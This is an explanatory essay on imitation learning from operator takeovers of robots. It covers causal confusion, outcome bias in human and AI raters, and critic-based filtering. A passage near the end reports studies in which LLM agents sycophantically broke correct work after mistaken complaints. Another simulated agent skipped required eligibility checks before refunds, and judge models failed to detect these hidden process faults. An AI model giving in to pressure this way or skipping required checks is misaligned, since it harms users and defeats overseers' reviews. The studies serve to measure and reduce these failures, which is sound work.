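A learner can also go wrong even when it sees everything the overseer saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose dashboard lights up when the driver brakes. A clone trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on, because the light predicts the recorded braking very well. On the road, the light stays off until the clone brakes, so the clone doesn't stop for a pedestrian. The same network drives well if it is trained with the dashboard hidden.

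The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains how causal confusion differs from the package example. In causal confusion, the learner has access to all the expert's inputs but doesn't know which ones the expert used. Corrections contain many misleading cues. For example, if a camera can see the operator's control arm, a clone might learn to begin a rescue when that arm moves. An outcome filter won't remove this cue, because it also appears in every successful takeover.

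A record of past movements can also mislead a clone. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from simulated driving in which giving the clone the car's recent path improved its predictions on held-out recordings. But the car then travelled little more than half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 on average, up from 3.4, though both figures varied widely). *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, because the clone repeats its previous action instead of responding to the scene.

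De Haan and colleagues train one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden. To find which inputs matter, they then run it with different subsets hidden, or ask the expert about states where the network's action changes with the subset. On two simple control tasks, tens of trial runs were enough. Running the network also worked on Atari games, but asking the expert did not, perhaps because agreeing with the expert is a poor measure of playing well. The method needs inputs that separate cleanly into factors, which raw camera images don't.

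### Mistaking one's own choice for the overseer's

Even a well-fitted clone can wrongly treat its own actions as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A model trained on the expert's choices, but not told where the prize is, opens each box half the time. Once it has picked a box, it predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the chosen box always held the prize in its training data.

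Ortega and colleagues call this a *delusion*. It differs from the confounding in the package example, where the recordings give a false picture of which correction works. The delusion arises later, when the model treats its own action as though an informed expert had chosen it. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact, $a$ the action and $o$ what follows, the deluded and the correct beliefs are

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)\quad\text{and}\quad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

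The correct version drops $P(a\mid\theta)$, since the model's own choice reveals nothing about a fact it didn't know.

Suppose a clone trained on all the corrections tries a gentle pull on the package, the pull fails, and nothing else changes. In the overseer's data, 60% of failed gentle pulls were on easy cases, because the overseer seldom pulled gently on hard ones. But the clone pulled without knowing the difficulty, so the chance that its case is easy is 14%. If it uses the 60% figure and then corrects as the overseer would for each difficulty, it will pull gently again 58% of the time, instead of the 21% that the correct figure gives.

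Ortega and colleagues extend the point to models that act on a requested result. Asking such a model for a high return can make it act as if the hidden circumstances were favourable when they are not. Filtering corrections by success causes a similar problem, because it leaves too many easy cases in the clone's training data.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues studied this problem over many steps in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022). In their task, one of five levers is correct for a whole episode, and each pull gives a noisy signal of whether that lever is correct. The expert knows the correct lever and only occasionally pulls a wrong one. In some settings, a clone given its full history picked a lever at random and pulled it for all 2,000 steps, even when repeated signals indicated it was wrong, so it was right only one time in five.

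DAgger, in which the expert labels states the learner has reached, matched the expert wherever the signals carried any information. In a simulated running task with a hidden target speed, adding the last five steps as input made a plain behavior-cloning policy worse but did no comparable harm to DAgger. The theory behind these results requires that the hidden fact stay the same throughout an episode, that it become apparent over time, and that early mistakes be recoverable. A single attempt to free a package may be too short for the learner to work out the hidden fact and recover from early mistakes.

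Takeovers provide some of what DAgger provides, because the robot has usually made its own mistake just before the operator steps in. But when the operator makes several corrections in a row, the later ones come after the operator's actions, not the robot's. A clone can still learn from those later corrections that a first choice is usually well informed.

### Giving both sides the same information

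The most direct remedy is to record what the overseer used. A force sensor might tell easy packages from hard ones, for example. Even if the robot won't have that sensor later, the developer can use the log to work out how each correction would perform without it:

$$P(\text{success}\mid do(a))=\sum_u P(u)\,P(\text{success}\mid a,u).$$

Here $u$ is the difficulty. The formula gives 65% for the gentle correction and 77.5% for the forceful one, which ranks them correctly. It requires a log that includes the corrections that failed and records every hidden factor that affects both the choice of correction and the result. It also assumes that the overseer tried each correction at each level of difficulty.

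Developers can instead restrict the overseer to what the learner sees. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) had an operator steer one of a group of small robots that push boxes into a bin. The operator could see the whole workspace in one condition and only the robot's live camera feed in the other. Policies trained on the camera-only demonstrations did substantially better, even though the operator may have made worse decisions with less information. Matsumoto and colleagues used real robots and averaged each score over three runs, but they did not study takeovers or filter by outcome. Restricting the operator's view to improve the data could be dangerous when a takeover has to prevent an accident.

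*What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) describes a related problem with robot hands. Demonstrations that are consistent for the operator can be inconsistent for a policy that lacks the cues the operator used. *GABRIL* (2025) addresses the opposite problem, too many cues, by using records of human gaze to reduce the cloned policy's reliance on irrelevant parts of the image. This assumes that people look at what they base their decisions on, and gaze can't reveal what the operator felt or already knew.

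Another option is to give the learner a longer history. This fits the finding by Teegavarapu and colleagues that people take over after progress has stalled, which a single camera frame may not show. But a longer history only helps if the hidden factor has left a trace in it, and it also makes copycat behaviour more likely, where the clone predicts the next movement from the last few instead of from the scene. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a second person deliberately disturbs the target or the path while the operator is working, and the operator recovers. This makes recent movements a less reliable guide to the next one, which encourages the clone to use the scene.

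Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use history to deal with a second kind of hidden factor as well. Besides facts that only the expert knows, they allow for noise that neither side sees, such as a gust that disturbs both the robot's position and its recorded action. They assume that the noise simply adds to the expert's intended action and is unrelated to noise from $k$ steps earlier. The history up to that earlier point, $h_{t-k}$, then still helps to predict the current situation but has no connection with the current noise. They look for a policy $\pi_h$ that satisfies

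$$\mathbb{E}\big[a_t-\pi_h(h_t)\mid h_{t-k}\big]=0.$$

The learner's errors must average zero for every possible earlier history. Meeting this condition recovers the best imitation of the expert that the history allows, provided the noise fades within the assumed time.

Filtering by outcome first would generally break this method. The earlier history and the current noise both affect whether an episode succeeds, so keeping only successes can link them, just as it linked the coin toss to the difficulty. A developer who wants to use both the method and the filter should correct for the noise on all the recordings before filtering them.

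### Choosing some corrections at random

Randomising the choice between corrections removes the need to know what the overseer saw, because the choice then can't depend on the difficulty. In the package example, roughly 200 randomised uses of each correction would give an 80% chance of detecting the forceful one's advantage at the usual 5% significance level. Those 400 takeovers would produce about 12 more failures than if the overseer had chosen the corrections.

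The developer has to label the randomised takeovers and analyse them separately. If the developer mixes them with the others, the filter still favours the gentle correction unless more than about 63% of all takeovers are randomised. A clone trained only on the randomised successes would succeed 71.8% of the time. Comparing the two corrections' success rates in the randomised takeovers is much more useful, because it shows that always using the forceful correction would succeed 77.5% of the time.

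Letting a coin decide assumes that both corrections are acceptable. If the overseer knows that one of them would injure someone, the coin can be used only in a simulator. Huang and colleagues did something similar in a third simulated maze, where rocks fell on the short route. They overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait, which produced the collisions missing from the original data. Their method then succeeded 81.5% of the time, compared with 62.9% for the ordinary version. Only their method trained on these forced crossings, so the experiment doesn't show how much the extra data would have helped the other methods.

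Letting the clone practise alone also breaks the link between its choices and the hidden difficulty, since it can't see that difficulty. If the filtered clone in the package example makes the next batch of corrections itself, its success rate rises from 70.3% to 70.9% after one more round and 71.4% after two. Further rounds would slowly bring it towards 77.5%. This works only if the overseer doesn't step in, or at least doesn't step in more often on hard cases.

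### Working out how wrong the recordings could be

When none of this is possible, a developer can calculate the range of success rates that the recordings allow. The overseer used the gentle correction in half of all cases, and it worked in 85% of them. In the other half, nobody knows how it would have done. Its success rate if used everywhere must therefore lie between

$$0.5\times0.85+0.5\times0=42.5\%\quad\text{and}\quad0.5\times0.85+0.5\times1=92.5\%.$$

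The same calculation gives 31.75% to 81.75% for the forceful correction. These *Manski bounds*, named after the economist Charles Manski, make no assumption about the hidden factor. Each range contains the true value, but the two overlap too much to show which correction is better. A learner that chose the correction with the better worst case would pick the gentle one, which is actually worse.

Pessimism worked much better for Huang and colleagues. Their method learns to predict what would have happened if the demonstrator had acted differently, and leans towards predicting bad outcomes where the recordings leave the outcome uncertain. It reached 91.9% success beside the lava and 100% in the swamp, taking the safe route every time. The demonstrator often paused in the dangerous corridor, which left a lot of room to predict bad outcomes there, but presumably had little reason to pause on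 the safe route. With continuous movements, the method also has to assume that similar actions have similar effects. Pessimism can only lead the learner to a safe alternative if the recordings contain one.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) uses *proxies*, observable signs of the hidden factor, to recover the expected reward. The proxies must carry enough information to distinguish the hidden factor's values, and a weak sign such as a slightly slower approach may not.

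A sensitivity analysis instead calculates how strong the confounding would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose each correction's recorded success rate could differ by up to $\delta$ from the rate it would have had in the cases where the overseer chose the other one. The gentle correction's rate, if used everywhere, could then be as low as $85\%-\delta/2$, and the forceful one's as high as $63.5\%+\delta/2$. These are equal when $\delta$ is 21.5 percentage points, so the gentle correction's lead is guaranteed only if the true differences are smaller than that. The true differences are 40 points for the gentle correction and 28 for the forceful one, but the developer would have to estimate them from knowledge of the task. Like the formula for recorded difficulty, these calculations need the failures as well as the successes.

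## How people judge and copy decisions by their results

Someone who labels a correction can report whether it worked, for example whether the package went into the base, which is a fact that a good camera could record. They can also judge whether the operator chose a good correction, a decision the operator had to make before anyone knew how it would turn out. If raters could judge these decisions well, developers could use their ratings to tell sound corrections from lucky ones, and to spot dangerous ones before they break something.

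Raters usually know the result, though, and it tends to affect their judgement. *Outcome bias* means rating a decision by its result even when the result gives no new information about the decision's quality. An outcome filter does this by design, and can still work well when there are enough recordings. But when a rater does it, the developer thinks the rating adds information when it may largely repeat the result.

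### The same operation with two endings

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students read 15 short medical cases and rated each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man has stopped working because of a heart condition. A bypass would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to go ahead. The students gave this decision an average rating of 0.85 when they read that the operation succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man died.

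Baron and Hershey ran four experiments of this kind, with different people and materials.

| Experiment | People | Decisions | Scale | Average gap between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | Surgery and medical tests | −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 41 | Surgery and medical tests | −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 3 | 40 | Gambles for money | −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
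| 4 | 29 | Surgery and medical tests | −30 to 30 | 2.9 |

The students in the first experiment didn't always show the bias. They rated the two endings equally in 46% of the pairs, favoured the good ending in 44% and favoured the bad one in 9%. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students afterwards whether they should have taken the result into account. Seven said no, though all seven had shown the bias. Four of the eight believed the result hadn't influenced them, but all four had rated decisions with good endings higher on average.

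A physician might know things that a one-paragraph description leaves out, so a death could reasonably suggest that the physician had misread the case. Baron and Hershey tried to rule this out. In the third experiment, they used gambles on a fair roulette wheel and told participants that the gambler knew no more than they did. In the fourth, they told participants that the physician had no further information, that nobody could discover any, and that other hospital staff would carry out the operation. They then counted ratings of the decisions only from participants who agreed that the result shouldn't matter.

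The fourth experiment gave the smallest gap, about 5% of the scale compared with 12% in the first. The roulette experiment left just as little to guess but produced the largest gap, about 17% of the scale. This is evidence against the idea that much of the gap in the first experiment came from reasonable guesses about what the physician knew. Some people in the fourth experiment may also have doubted the instructions. One person who thought the result should count explained that a good result "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions".

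In the gambles, readers also judged a choice partly by how the rejected option would have turned out. A man could take \$200 or an 80% chance of \$300. When he took the \$200, readers rated his choice 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won. Developers might replay a takeover without the overseer to find out whether it was needed. Raters who see the replay may mark down a sensible takeover because the robot happened to succeed alone that one time, so developers should be careful about showing it to them.

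The cause of the bias is less clear. Baron and Hershey suspected that a bad result draws attention to the arguments against a decision, so that a death makes the 8% risk seem more important. When they asked people to rate the importance of each argument, the ratings shifted as expected for physicians' decisions to operate, but not for patients' decisions or for tests. They concluded that attention explains at most part of the effect.

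### A larger replication

Twenty students is a small sample, and each student saw both endings of every case. The matching cases were spaced as far apart as possible, but many students remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication with 692 people recruited online, using only the heart operation case. Each person saw one ending, much as a rater would normally see a single recording of a takeover.

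| Who decided to operate | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Standardised difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 |

The standardised difference, Cohen's $d$, is the gap divided by the spread of the ratings. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 large. The original values were 0.53 and 0.21, but Aiyer and colleagues warn against comparing them directly with the new ones because the designs differ.

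Participants in the replication also rated whether the result *should* count, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), and the average was above 4. Only 44 people answered 1 or 2, and they too rated successful decisions higher ($d=0.64$). By contrast, nearly all of Baron and Hershey's students said the result was irrelevant. A company that hires raters online and simply asks them whether a correction was good should expect most of them to think the result is relevant.

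Some of this larger effect may be reasonable. The replication used the wording of the original first experiment, which didn't state that the physician knew nothing more than the reader. The gap was bigger for the physician than for the patient, as one would expect if readers thought a physician had extra information. So the replication shows that results strongly influence ratings, but it is a less strict test of whether that influence is a mistake.

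Aiyer and colleagues also tested possible explanations for the bias. People held the decision-maker more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.0 compared with 5.5 out of 7), and thought more people would have made the same choice (4.0 compared with 3.8 out of 5). An exploratory analysis suggested that this second belief accounted for about 15% of the bias. No group rated the decision without knowing the result, so the study can't separate extra credit for good luck from extra blame for bad luck, and it is the extra credit that matters for a developer who discards failures.

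### When a result is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that judges should sometimes use results. If the decision-maker knew something the judge doesn't, a good result makes it more likely that this knowledge supported the decision. A rater who has only the video of a hard pull can reasonably take its success as a sign that the operator had felt how firmly the package was stuck.

Bayes' rule gives the right size for this adjustment. Suppose a rater isn't sure whether a video shows the good correction, which works 90% of the time, or the poor one, which works 40% of the time. A success multiplies the odds that it was the good one by $0.9/0.4=2.25$, and a failure multiplies them by $0.1/0.6=1/6$.

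| Rater's confidence that it was the good correction | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 14% |
| 90% | 95% | 60% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

A rater who has no idea whether a correction was good should change their judgment considerably after seeing the result, especially if the correction failed. If the rater already knows for certain, their judgment should not change, because the result then reflects only luck. Outcome bias is any change beyond these amounts.

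Baron and Hershey's fourth experiment allows a rough check of whether people adjust in this way. In half of the surgery cases, the death rate was uncertain: one hospital study found 4% and another found 12%. If both are equally credible, the best estimate is 8%. One survival should lower that estimate only to 7.8%, and one death should raise it to 10%. When the rate is known to be 8%, a single case shouldn't change the estimate. If people were learning about the risk from the results, their ratings should have moved more in the uncertain cases. Baron and Hershey found no significant difference, though with 29 people they could have missed a modest one. Even a better estimate of the risk wouldn't justify rating the decision differently, because the physician didn't have that estimate when choosing.

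Results can also legitimately be used to motivate people to try hard when nobody can observe their effort. According to the economist Bengt Holmström's *informativeness principle*, an imperfect sign of performance should be rewarded to the extent that it reflects performance. Researchers can therefore test the theory outside the laboratory if they can find successes and failures that are due only to chance.

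### Coaches and footballers

A basketball team that wins by one point has played about as well as one that loses by one point. Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), in *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, first applied this idea to professional American football. Coaches changed their strategy more often after a loss than after a win, even when the margin was tiny. The later version of the paper found the same pattern in professional basketball, including after losses that everyone had expected.

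Coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win, according to data from over 20,000 games that Price describes in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game*. The narrow result predicted almost nothing, since teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one had nearly identical records over the five games before and the five after. Meier, Flepp and Franck confirmed the jump in line-up changes in *Replication* (2023).

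The researchers also looked at opponents' free throws. A coach can influence how many the opponents get but has little effect on how many go in, because nobody defends the shot. If the opponents made 80% instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is small, but coaches have no good reason to react to the opponents' accuracy at all. According to BYU's *Moral victories might spare you losing again*, every coach in the sample made hasty changes, and a model of these decisions estimated that such changes caused about one extra loss per team per season.

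These coaches show that outcome bias affects experts with good data and a great deal to lose, not just careless students answering questionnaires. The coaches also had the score, which is much more informative than whether they won or lost. Pass-or-fail labels create the same artificial jump. A package that scrapes into the base and one that catches on the rim may have followed almost the same path, but the filter keeps only the first recording.

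Football shots that hit the post allow an even closer comparison. *Fooled by Performance Randomness* (Gauriot and Page, 2019) compared those that bounced into the goal with those that bounced away. According to The Conversation's *Skill vs luck*, the study had 2,387 goals and 10,679 misses, and matched shots taken from within 45 cm of each other. The two groups of players showed no visible difference in skill, but those who scored received much higher match ratings from sports journalists and more playing time from their coaches in the next match.

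The journalists' ratings are partly defensible, since a match rating may be meant to reflect what a player contributed, and a lucky goal still counts. The extra playing time is harder to defend, because the lucky scorers neither played better afterwards nor seemed likely to. UTS (2019) reports that the benefit was greatest when the goal decided the match, and for players who had not yet established themselves. It makes sense for coaches to react somewhat more to newcomers, because they know less about them, but they should not have learned anything about either group from a shot off the post.

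The credit people get for a lucky success can also depend on who they are. Woo-Mora and Kamel (2026), in *Skin Tone Penalties*, compared narrow goals with narrow misses and found that scoring raised the ratings of light-skinned players significantly more than those of other players. Raters who know which operator made a correction could introduce a similar bias into training data, even if all operators were equally skilled and lucky.

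### Trusting and copying the lucky

Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment comes closest to studying imitation, because it measured how willing people were to let someone who had just been lucky or unlucky decide for them. The 111 participants, all from a class on decision making, imagined that another student was choosing card decks for both of them. A red card would win each of them \$20. One deck had equal numbers of red and black cards, and the other had an unknown mixture. The other student used each deck once and either won both times or lost both times. Participants then stated how much they would pay, or need to receive, to let that student choose again.

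| What happened | More willing than before | Less willing | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown deck first, won twice | 13 | 1 | 15 |
| Unknown deck first, lost twice | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| Ordinary deck first, won twice | 5 | 0 | 22 |
| Ordinary deck first, lost twice | 2 | 8 | 16 |

Most people didn't change their minds, but those who did nearly always favoured the decision that happened to turn out well. In the first two rows, this was also the worse decision. If every mixture of cards in the unknown deck was equally likely at the start, drawing a red card raised the chance of another red from 50% to 67%, so the winner was wrong to switch to the ordinary deck. The loser had drawn a black card, which cut the chance of red to 33%, so switching was right. Participants had enough information to work this out, and a few did notice that the first card was evidence about the rest of the deck.

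The participants only imagined the money, but real financial decisions seem to follow the same pattern. Aiyer and colleagues cite research by König-Kersting and colleagues (2021) in which the results of risky investments affected people's trust in financial agents, even though chance alone determined those results.

There is a simple reason to expect that copying makes people take more risk, although the evidence above doesn't show it, because the lucky and the unlucky student used the same two decks. Suppose one option always pays 5, and a gamble pays 10 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, so it averages 4. If half the people in a group gamble and a newcomer then copies whoever earned the most, the newcomer will gamble as long as at least one gambler won.

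| People the newcomer can observe | Chance that the top earner gambled | Newcomer's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 92% | 4.1 |
| 20 | 99% | 4.0 |

Choosing at random would earn 4.5. More observations make the newcomer's choice worse here, because a larger group is more likely to contain a lucky gambler. Copying in proportion to earnings avoids this problem. With plenty of data, the gamble's share falls from 50% to 44%, and the average payoff rises from 4.5 to 4.6. Russo proved this rule safe for outcomes scored between 0 and 1. A developer who builds a training set from each week's most impressive rescue is instead copying the top earner.

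People may not correct for chance on their own when they judge decisions by their results. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance Neglect in Performance Judgments*, report experiments in which people systematically underestimated how much chance contributed to success and failure.

Lucky people can also get more opportunities, which makes their success look earned. A study of young researchers in the Netherlands, described in The Conversation, found that those who narrowly qualified for a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed out. The grant winners had not published more in the years after the award. If a developer gives more shifts to operators with good records, one operator's habits could make up a large share of the training data because of a few lucky takeovers early on.

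A *near miss* is a risky decision that could have caused harm but happened not to. Baron and Hershey discuss a study by Mitchell and Kalb (1981), in which nurses read about a colleague's mistakes, such as leaving a bed railing down. In one version the patient fell out of bed, and in another nothing happened. When the patient fell, the nurses held the colleague more responsible and judged that a bad result had been more likely. This may be partly reasonable, since a fall could indicate that the patient was restless and that the nurse should have noticed. But leaving a railing down is still a mistake when nobody falls, which is the case on most nights.

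### Rating a decision before anyone knows the result

Telling people about outcome bias is not enough. Many of Baron and Hershey's participants knew that the result shouldn't count, and it influenced them anyway. It would be more reliable to hide the result, for instance by cutting the video of a takeover just before the package goes in or gets stuck. This isn't always possible, because many corrections visibly start to succeed or fail while the operator is still making them. Hiding the result also removes fair evidence about what only the operator knew, but developers can recover that evidence by recording the result as a separate label and combining it with the rating afterwards.

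A rater who must eventually learn the result can commit to a rating first. Bui (2026) tested this idea on language models in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*. The name comes from a book by Annie Duke, who recommends writing down what you believe, why, and how confidently before you learn how a decision turned out.

In Bui's experiments, an agent finished a piece of work, such as a change to a program, and then received a user's complaint in place of a result. The complaint was sometimes wrong, and agents often responded by breaking correct work. Under the new method, before reading the complaint, the agent writes a private list of its main claims about the work, with its confidence in each and the checks that support it. If the complaint is vague and the agent was confident, the agent keeps the work and asks which case failed. If the complaint is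 specific, the agent checks it.

| Mistaken complaint about | Model | Correct work broken, ordinary agent | With claims written first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program change | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.4% | 0.0% |
| A program change | Gemini 4.0 Argon | 8.9% | 0.0% |
| A professional report | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| A professional report | Gemini 4.0 Argon | 0.0% | 6.7% |

Writing the same list after reading the complaint recovered very little of the improvement, which suggests that timing matters more than careful reflection. Telling agents to be stubborn also reduced needless changes, but only by making them reject valid criticism too. The method did slightly worse in the last row, though with just 20 reports the difference probably comes from a single case. Unlike a result, a complaint comes from someone the agent may want to please. The experiments are therefore good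 evidence that committing to a judgement early protects it from later pressure, but weaker evidence about human raters who watch a robot succeed.

Bui also describes a related method from *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026). The model calls a fresh copy of itself to assess a decision without the information that might bias the assessment. Humans can't do that, but a developer can come close by assigning a second rater who hasn't seen that information.

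Raters could also compare outcomes side by side. A rater who sees the same correction succeed in one video and fail in another has an obvious reason to rate both alike. The two surgery studies offer weak evidence for this idea. For the physician's decision to operate, the gap between endings was 0.9 points among students who saw both endings and 1.4 among people who saw only one. But the studies also differed in their participants and setting, and the students saw the matching cases far apart. To use side-by-side rating, the developer would also have to keep the failures.

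Drawing attention to people's intentions before the evaluation can also reduce outcome bias, according to work by Sezer and colleagues (2016) that Aiyer and colleagues describe. The operator could briefly record what they were trying to do in a takeover, and the rater could read this before watching how the takeover ended.

Instructions alone had mixed success in Nakayashiki's experiment, where language models wrote lessons from a tool's chance success or failure. Nakayashiki added three sentences telling the writer to judge the decision by what was known beforehand, and to recommend a change only if it had been unsound. After the better tool failed by chance, the instructions cut the rate at which models went on to choose the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5% on average. Results differed widely between models. The rate fell from 12.5% to zero for Gemini 3.8 Flash but did not improve for Mistral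 Large 4, going from 16.9% to 18.4%.

### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly ask a language model to do the rating, and early models appeared to be swayed by results even more than people are. In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) repeated eight psychology experiments with GPT-4, Claude 2.1, Gemini Pro and Llama 2. One tested *hindsight bias*, the tendency to think a result was predictable once you know it. According to Nakayashiki, the models showed a much larger effect than people when judging legal responsibility.

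Those models are now several generations old. In Nakayashiki's own experiment with models from 2026, the strongest ones, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, never picked the worse tool after reading a lesson about the better tool's unlucky failure. Qwen 3.8 Max picked it 39.1% of the time. The models were choosing a tool rather than grading a decision, but the comparison suggests that the choice of judge may matter as much as the instructions.

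A judge can also miss a bad decision because it never sees the decision. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a simulated customer-support desk where an agent must check that a customer is eligible before issuing a refund. If the agent skips the check but refunds the right amount, the customer gets the same reply as in a correct run. Mohammadi generated 100 correct runs and 300 with one deliberate fault each, such as a skipped check. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply was identical to the reply in the matching correct run.

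A judge model that read only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these hidden faults, depending on the type. It flagged the matching correct runs just as often, so it had not detected the faults. The flag rates on faulty runs alone would not have shown this, so the same comparison with matching correct runs would be a sensible test for any rater of corrections.

When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 hidden faults and none of the 100 correct runs. The instruction mattered as well as the information. When the model saw every step but was asked only about the reply, it flagged the hidden faults 69 percentage points more often than the matching correct runs, compared with 100 points when it had to check each step. Asking about the result seems to divert some of a judge's attention from how the agent reached it.

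The careful judge caught one of the four invented promises to customers every time, but the other three only once in 42 attempts. A smaller model flagged 99% of the faulty runs but also every correct one, so it couldn't tell them apart. The faults were artificial, and both models were small and fairly old, so a current frontier model would probably do better on the same test.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) includes this kind of bias in its catalogue for AI judges and calls it *fallacy oversight*. A judge with this bias ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct.

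Harm that doesn't affect the task is especially hard to spot. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) compared AI judges with expert labels on 292 runs by agents that used websites. The judges detected needless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84–90%. F1 combines the share of real cases that a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. For unintended side effects, judges based on ordinary language models scored only 27–34%. Only 19 of the runs had side effects, and the judges had no screenshots, so it is unclear whether they overlooked the harm or could not have seen it. Either way, a developer who relied on such a judge to remove runs that succeeded but caused harm would keep many of them.

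These tests don't show how the ending itself affects a judge's score, because Mohammadi kept the ending fixed and changed the decisions that led to it. Baron and Hershey's design keeps the decision fixed and changes the ending. To apply it to an AI judge, one would show the judge the complete record of a correction with two different endings and compare the scores.

### What outcome bias does to training labels

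The experiments show convincingly that knowing a result changes how people rate a decision, but they don't provide a number that a developer can apply to corrections, because none of the participants labelled robot takeovers. They read short descriptions of surgery or gambling, or worked in professional sport. A person who rates hundreds of takeovers will see similar corrections end differently, and may learn to discount luck. That person may also get tired and only check whether the package went in.

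Outcome bias hardly matters when raters label only whether an attempt succeeded, but it does matter when the developer also asks them to rate the quality of the operator's decisions. Lu and colleagues' raters could be completely biased about decision quality and still label every insertion correctly.

Suppose a developer keeps a correction only if it succeeded and a rater approved of it. Half of the corrections are good and succeed 90% of the time, and the other half are poor and succeed 40% of the time. A rater who doesn't know the result approves 80% of the good corrections and 20% of the poor ones. After watching a correction succeed, the same rater approves 95% of the good ones and 60% of the poor ones.

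| What the developer keeps | Share of good corrections | Success rate of a perfect clone |
|---|---|---|
| All successes | 69% | 74.6% |
| Successes that the rater approved after seeing the result | 78% | 79.0% |
| Successes that the rater approved without seeing the result | 90% | 85.0% |

Outcome bias has removed more than half of the benefit the rater could have added, because the rater's judgments partly repeat the filter for success. The clone is still better than it would have been without a rater. If the bias were total, the rater would approve every success and have no effect on training. The damage is therefore limited when the difference in success rates is ordinary.

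The risk is greater when raters are supposed to catch something that the result doesn't show. A forceful correction that works 95% of the time but sometimes breaks the equipment will look fine in nearly every recording. The developer might ask raters whether each correction was safe, hoping to learn of the danger before the first accident. Raters who judge safety by whether anything broke will approve the forceful correction for the same reason that the filter does. Developers have the most to gain from hiding the result in this case, and hiding it is easy because an experienced operator can often tell that a pull is too hard before the result is visible.

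## Scoring each action instead of keeping whole successes

To separate good corrections from lucky ones, developers can also train a critic on many recordings to estimate how likely success is or how soon it will come. They then use these estimates to choose which individual actions the robot should imitate.

A critic averages over similar situations, much as ESPER averages over similar behaviour. If a poor correction has worked in 40% of comparable recordings, an accurate critic scores it at 40%, even in a recording where it succeeded. The critic can also score moments within an episode, giving a low score to a slip and a high score to the rescue that followed. For either use, it must be trained on the failed recordings as well as the successful ones.

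Suppose again that half of an overseer's corrections are good and work 90% of the time, and the other half are poor and work 40% of the time.

| What the developer clones | Share of good corrections | Success rate of a perfect clone |
|---|---|---|
| All corrections | 50% | 65% |
| Corrections that succeeded | 69% | 74.6% |
| Corrections that an accurate critic scores above average | 100% | 90% |

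The critic needs only one round because its label doesn't depend on how a particular attempt ended. But if it ranks the two corrections in the wrong order, the clone always picks the worse one and succeeds 40% of the time. With the outcome filter, the clone's success rate could not have fallen below 65%, given unlimited data and accurate labels.

### Copying only the actions a critic prefers

An early version comes from Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*. A simulated robot arm learned by trial and error, helped by 100 human demonstrations. Cloning the demonstrations helps at first but later holds the robot to the demonstrators' level. Their *Q-filter* therefore applies the cloning loss only where the critic prefers the demonstrated action $a_i$ to the robot's own:

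$$L=\sum_i\lVert\pi(s_i)-a_i\rVert^2\;\mathbb 1\big[Q(s_i,a_i)>Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\big].$$

As the robot improves, fewer demonstrated actions pass. One task was to slide a puck to a target beyond the robot's reach. Only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, so an outcome filter would have discarded the other 93. The full method, which also relabelled failures with the goals they happened to reach, learned this task about twice as fast as the same kind of reinforcement learning without demonstrations.

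*A Closer Look at Advantage-Filtered Behavioral Cloning in High-Noise Datasets* (Grigsby and Qi, 2021) describes a family of similar methods called *advantage-filtered behavioural cloning*. These methods either keep a recorded action only if its estimated advantage is above zero, or weight it by an exponential of the advantage. Grigsby and Qi tested the hard cutoff on simulated robots that can score up to 1,000, using recordings from policies of varying quality.

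| Recordings | Plain cloning | Advantage filter | Advantage filter with prioritised sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 100,000 expert steps among 6.95 million | 69 | 502 | 828 |
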